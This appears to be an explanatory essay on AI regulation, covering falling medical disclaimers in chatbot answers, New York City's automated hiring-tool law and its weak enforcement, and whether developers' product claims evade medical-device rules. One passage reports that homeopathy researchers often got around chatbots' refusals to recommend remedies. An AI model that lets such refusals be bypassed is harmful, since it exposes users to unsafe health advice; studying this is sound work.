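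Newer models may be more cautious when answering text questions than when interpreting images. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of questions about back pain, 82.8% of the text answers included a disclaimer, compared with 28% of the answers about images. ChatGPT 5 Plus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included no disclaimers in their answers about images. The 28% figure is imprecise because there were only 50 image answers across all the models, but the low rate matters because users are most likely to want a diagnosis when they share an image.

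Supplement buyers mostly ignored disclaimers, so the disappearance of disclaimers from chatbots may not have made users much less safe. The change is more interesting as evidence of how developers behave. If a developer says its product is not for diagnosis, but its models interpret test results without including that disclaimer, the developer is relying on a statement that most users will never read.

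### New York's hiring law

New York City provides the best evidence outside health of what happens when companies decide for themselves whether a law applies to them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. DCWP's *AEDT FAQ* explains that employers may not use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices. An independent auditor must do the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

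The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software to score applicants. One interviews the ten people with the highest scores, and the other treats the score as one of five equally important factors. Only the first needs an audit, but an applicant cannot tell which kind of employer she is dealing with. The law firm Fisher Phillips confirms in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers can properly say they are not covered if human managers play the predominant role.

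In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for evidence of compliance, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that, among 391 employers, the students found 18 with published audits and 13 with notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that had open jobs in the city at the time, only 14 had published an audit.

The other 253 did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might have concluded that its tool was not covered. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have kept an audit private, sent its notices by email, or posted everything on a page that the students could not find. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

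The count is weak evidence of how many employers complied with the law. If 40% of the 267 employers used tools covered by the law, about 107 needed an audit and only 13% of those had published one. If 6% used such tools, 16 needed an audit and 88% had published one. The students' findings fit both assumptions, but the two would call for opposite responses from the city.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

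There are also signs that employers held back bad results. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, and a ratio below 0.8 can be a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below it. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then not published it. This evidence is second-hand, but employers would have a reason to withhold a bad audit, since it could help a rejected applicant sue.

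The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP.

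If all 17 problems were real violations and included the one that DCWP found, an employer with a faulty audit had about a 6% chance of being caught. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, so the expected fine was at most about $32,000 a year. An employer that published nothing was probably even less likely to be caught, because the city relied on complaints and applicants rarely knew enough to make one.

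Enforcement may now improve. DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and agreed to ask for interviews and tool demonstrations where appropriate. A demonstration could show what a tool does, but DCWP would also need hiring records to see how much weight managers give the tool's scores. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the agency had a more aggressive commissioner, more money and a new research division. WilmerHale advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

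Legislators are also trying other approaches. According to Fisher Phillips, state bills would extend coverage to tools that do not play the main role, and would let applicants sue developers as well as employers. Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how these tools affect employees (New York City Council, 2026).

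### What developers can see and change

A chatbot's developer can find out what people use it for, whereas a company that sells ginseng does not know whether a customer wants more energy or is treating himself for diabetes. OpenAI, for example, has estimated how many people ask about health. It also says that when someone starts a health conversation in ordinary ChatGPT, ChatGPT will suggest moving to ChatGPT Health, so the software can recognise a health conversation as it happens. If OpenAI can use that ability to offer extra privacy, it could also use it to apply medical safeguards.

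Anonymous totals would be enough to show a regulator that millions of people ask about test results. Neither the regulator nor the developer would need to read individual conversations about depression or HIV. OpenAI promises to store health conversations separately and not to train its models on them, and users have good reason to want that.

Developers can also change an AI product after people have started using it, which a manufacturer can't do with a capsule it has already sold. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, a 2026 study, found that chatbots' refusals to recommend remedies clustered by date. The researchers concluded that the refusals had more to do with changes to the chatbots than with the patients' health complaints. The developers could adjust how cautious their products were without changing a label or telling anyone.

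These changes make it harder to prove a product's purpose later. A prosecutor could fill Acclarent's sinus device with saline years after its launch and watch it leak, but one who wants to know how a chatbot answered medical questions last spring may find that the developer has replaced it twice since then. The FDA controls updates to medical devices by letting makers submit a plan of future changes for approval and requiring the changes to stay within it. General chatbots are not subject to such plans because their developers have not declared a medical purpose.

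Developers can also restrict uses more precisely than supplement makers can. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom at launch. Meta seems to have blocked some medical answers from Llama-3 after the model had started writing them. These restrictions are imperfect, and the homeopathy researchers often got around the chatbots' refusals. Still, a ginseng seller cannot stop a capsule from working at certain times or in certain countries.

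### Evasion or honest uncertainty

According to the Petrie-Flom article, OpenAI "plausibly" worded its marketing to avoid the definition of a medical device. That reading is reasonable, but the public evidence does not prove it. A company might say its chatbot is not for diagnosis either to escape FDA regulation or because its doctors sincerely believe nobody should rely on it for one. In the Acclarent case, prosecutors could distinguish between these motives because they had a project specification that named the steroid, but no comparable document about ChatGPT Health is public.

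The reason for the decline in disclaimers is also unknown. Developers might have removed them to make their models sound more authoritative, or because users were tired of reading the same sentence. The decline might also be an unintended side effect of training models to give more direct answers. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which changes were responsible because the companies do not publish how these features work.

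The law is sometimes unclear. The FDA acknowledged in its summary for the advisory committee that generative AI can make it hard for users to tell which products fall under the agency's authority, and for makers to know what evidence to provide. Employers in New York had to decide whether a score counted for more than a manager's impression, something many of them had probably never measured. Some of the 23 that said the law did not apply to them were surely right.

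Contradictory statements, such as Slingshot AI's wellness claim to the FDA and its therapy slogan for Ash, are better evidence of evasion than a disclaimer alone. They may still have an innocent explanation, because the people who write slogans do not always talk to the people who write to regulators. That explanation would fail if the company had kept the slogan after its lawyers objected to it, but only internal records could show whether this happened.

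A declaration is also more believable if the company gave something up to make it true. The employer that stopped using automated tools for New York jobs lost whatever time those tools had saved. OpenAI disclaimed diagnosis but kept the features that users with a worrying test result would want most. It did give up European customers at launch, which may have been expensive, but it gave no reason in its announcement. Europe's privacy rules could explain the decision just as well as its medical device rules could.
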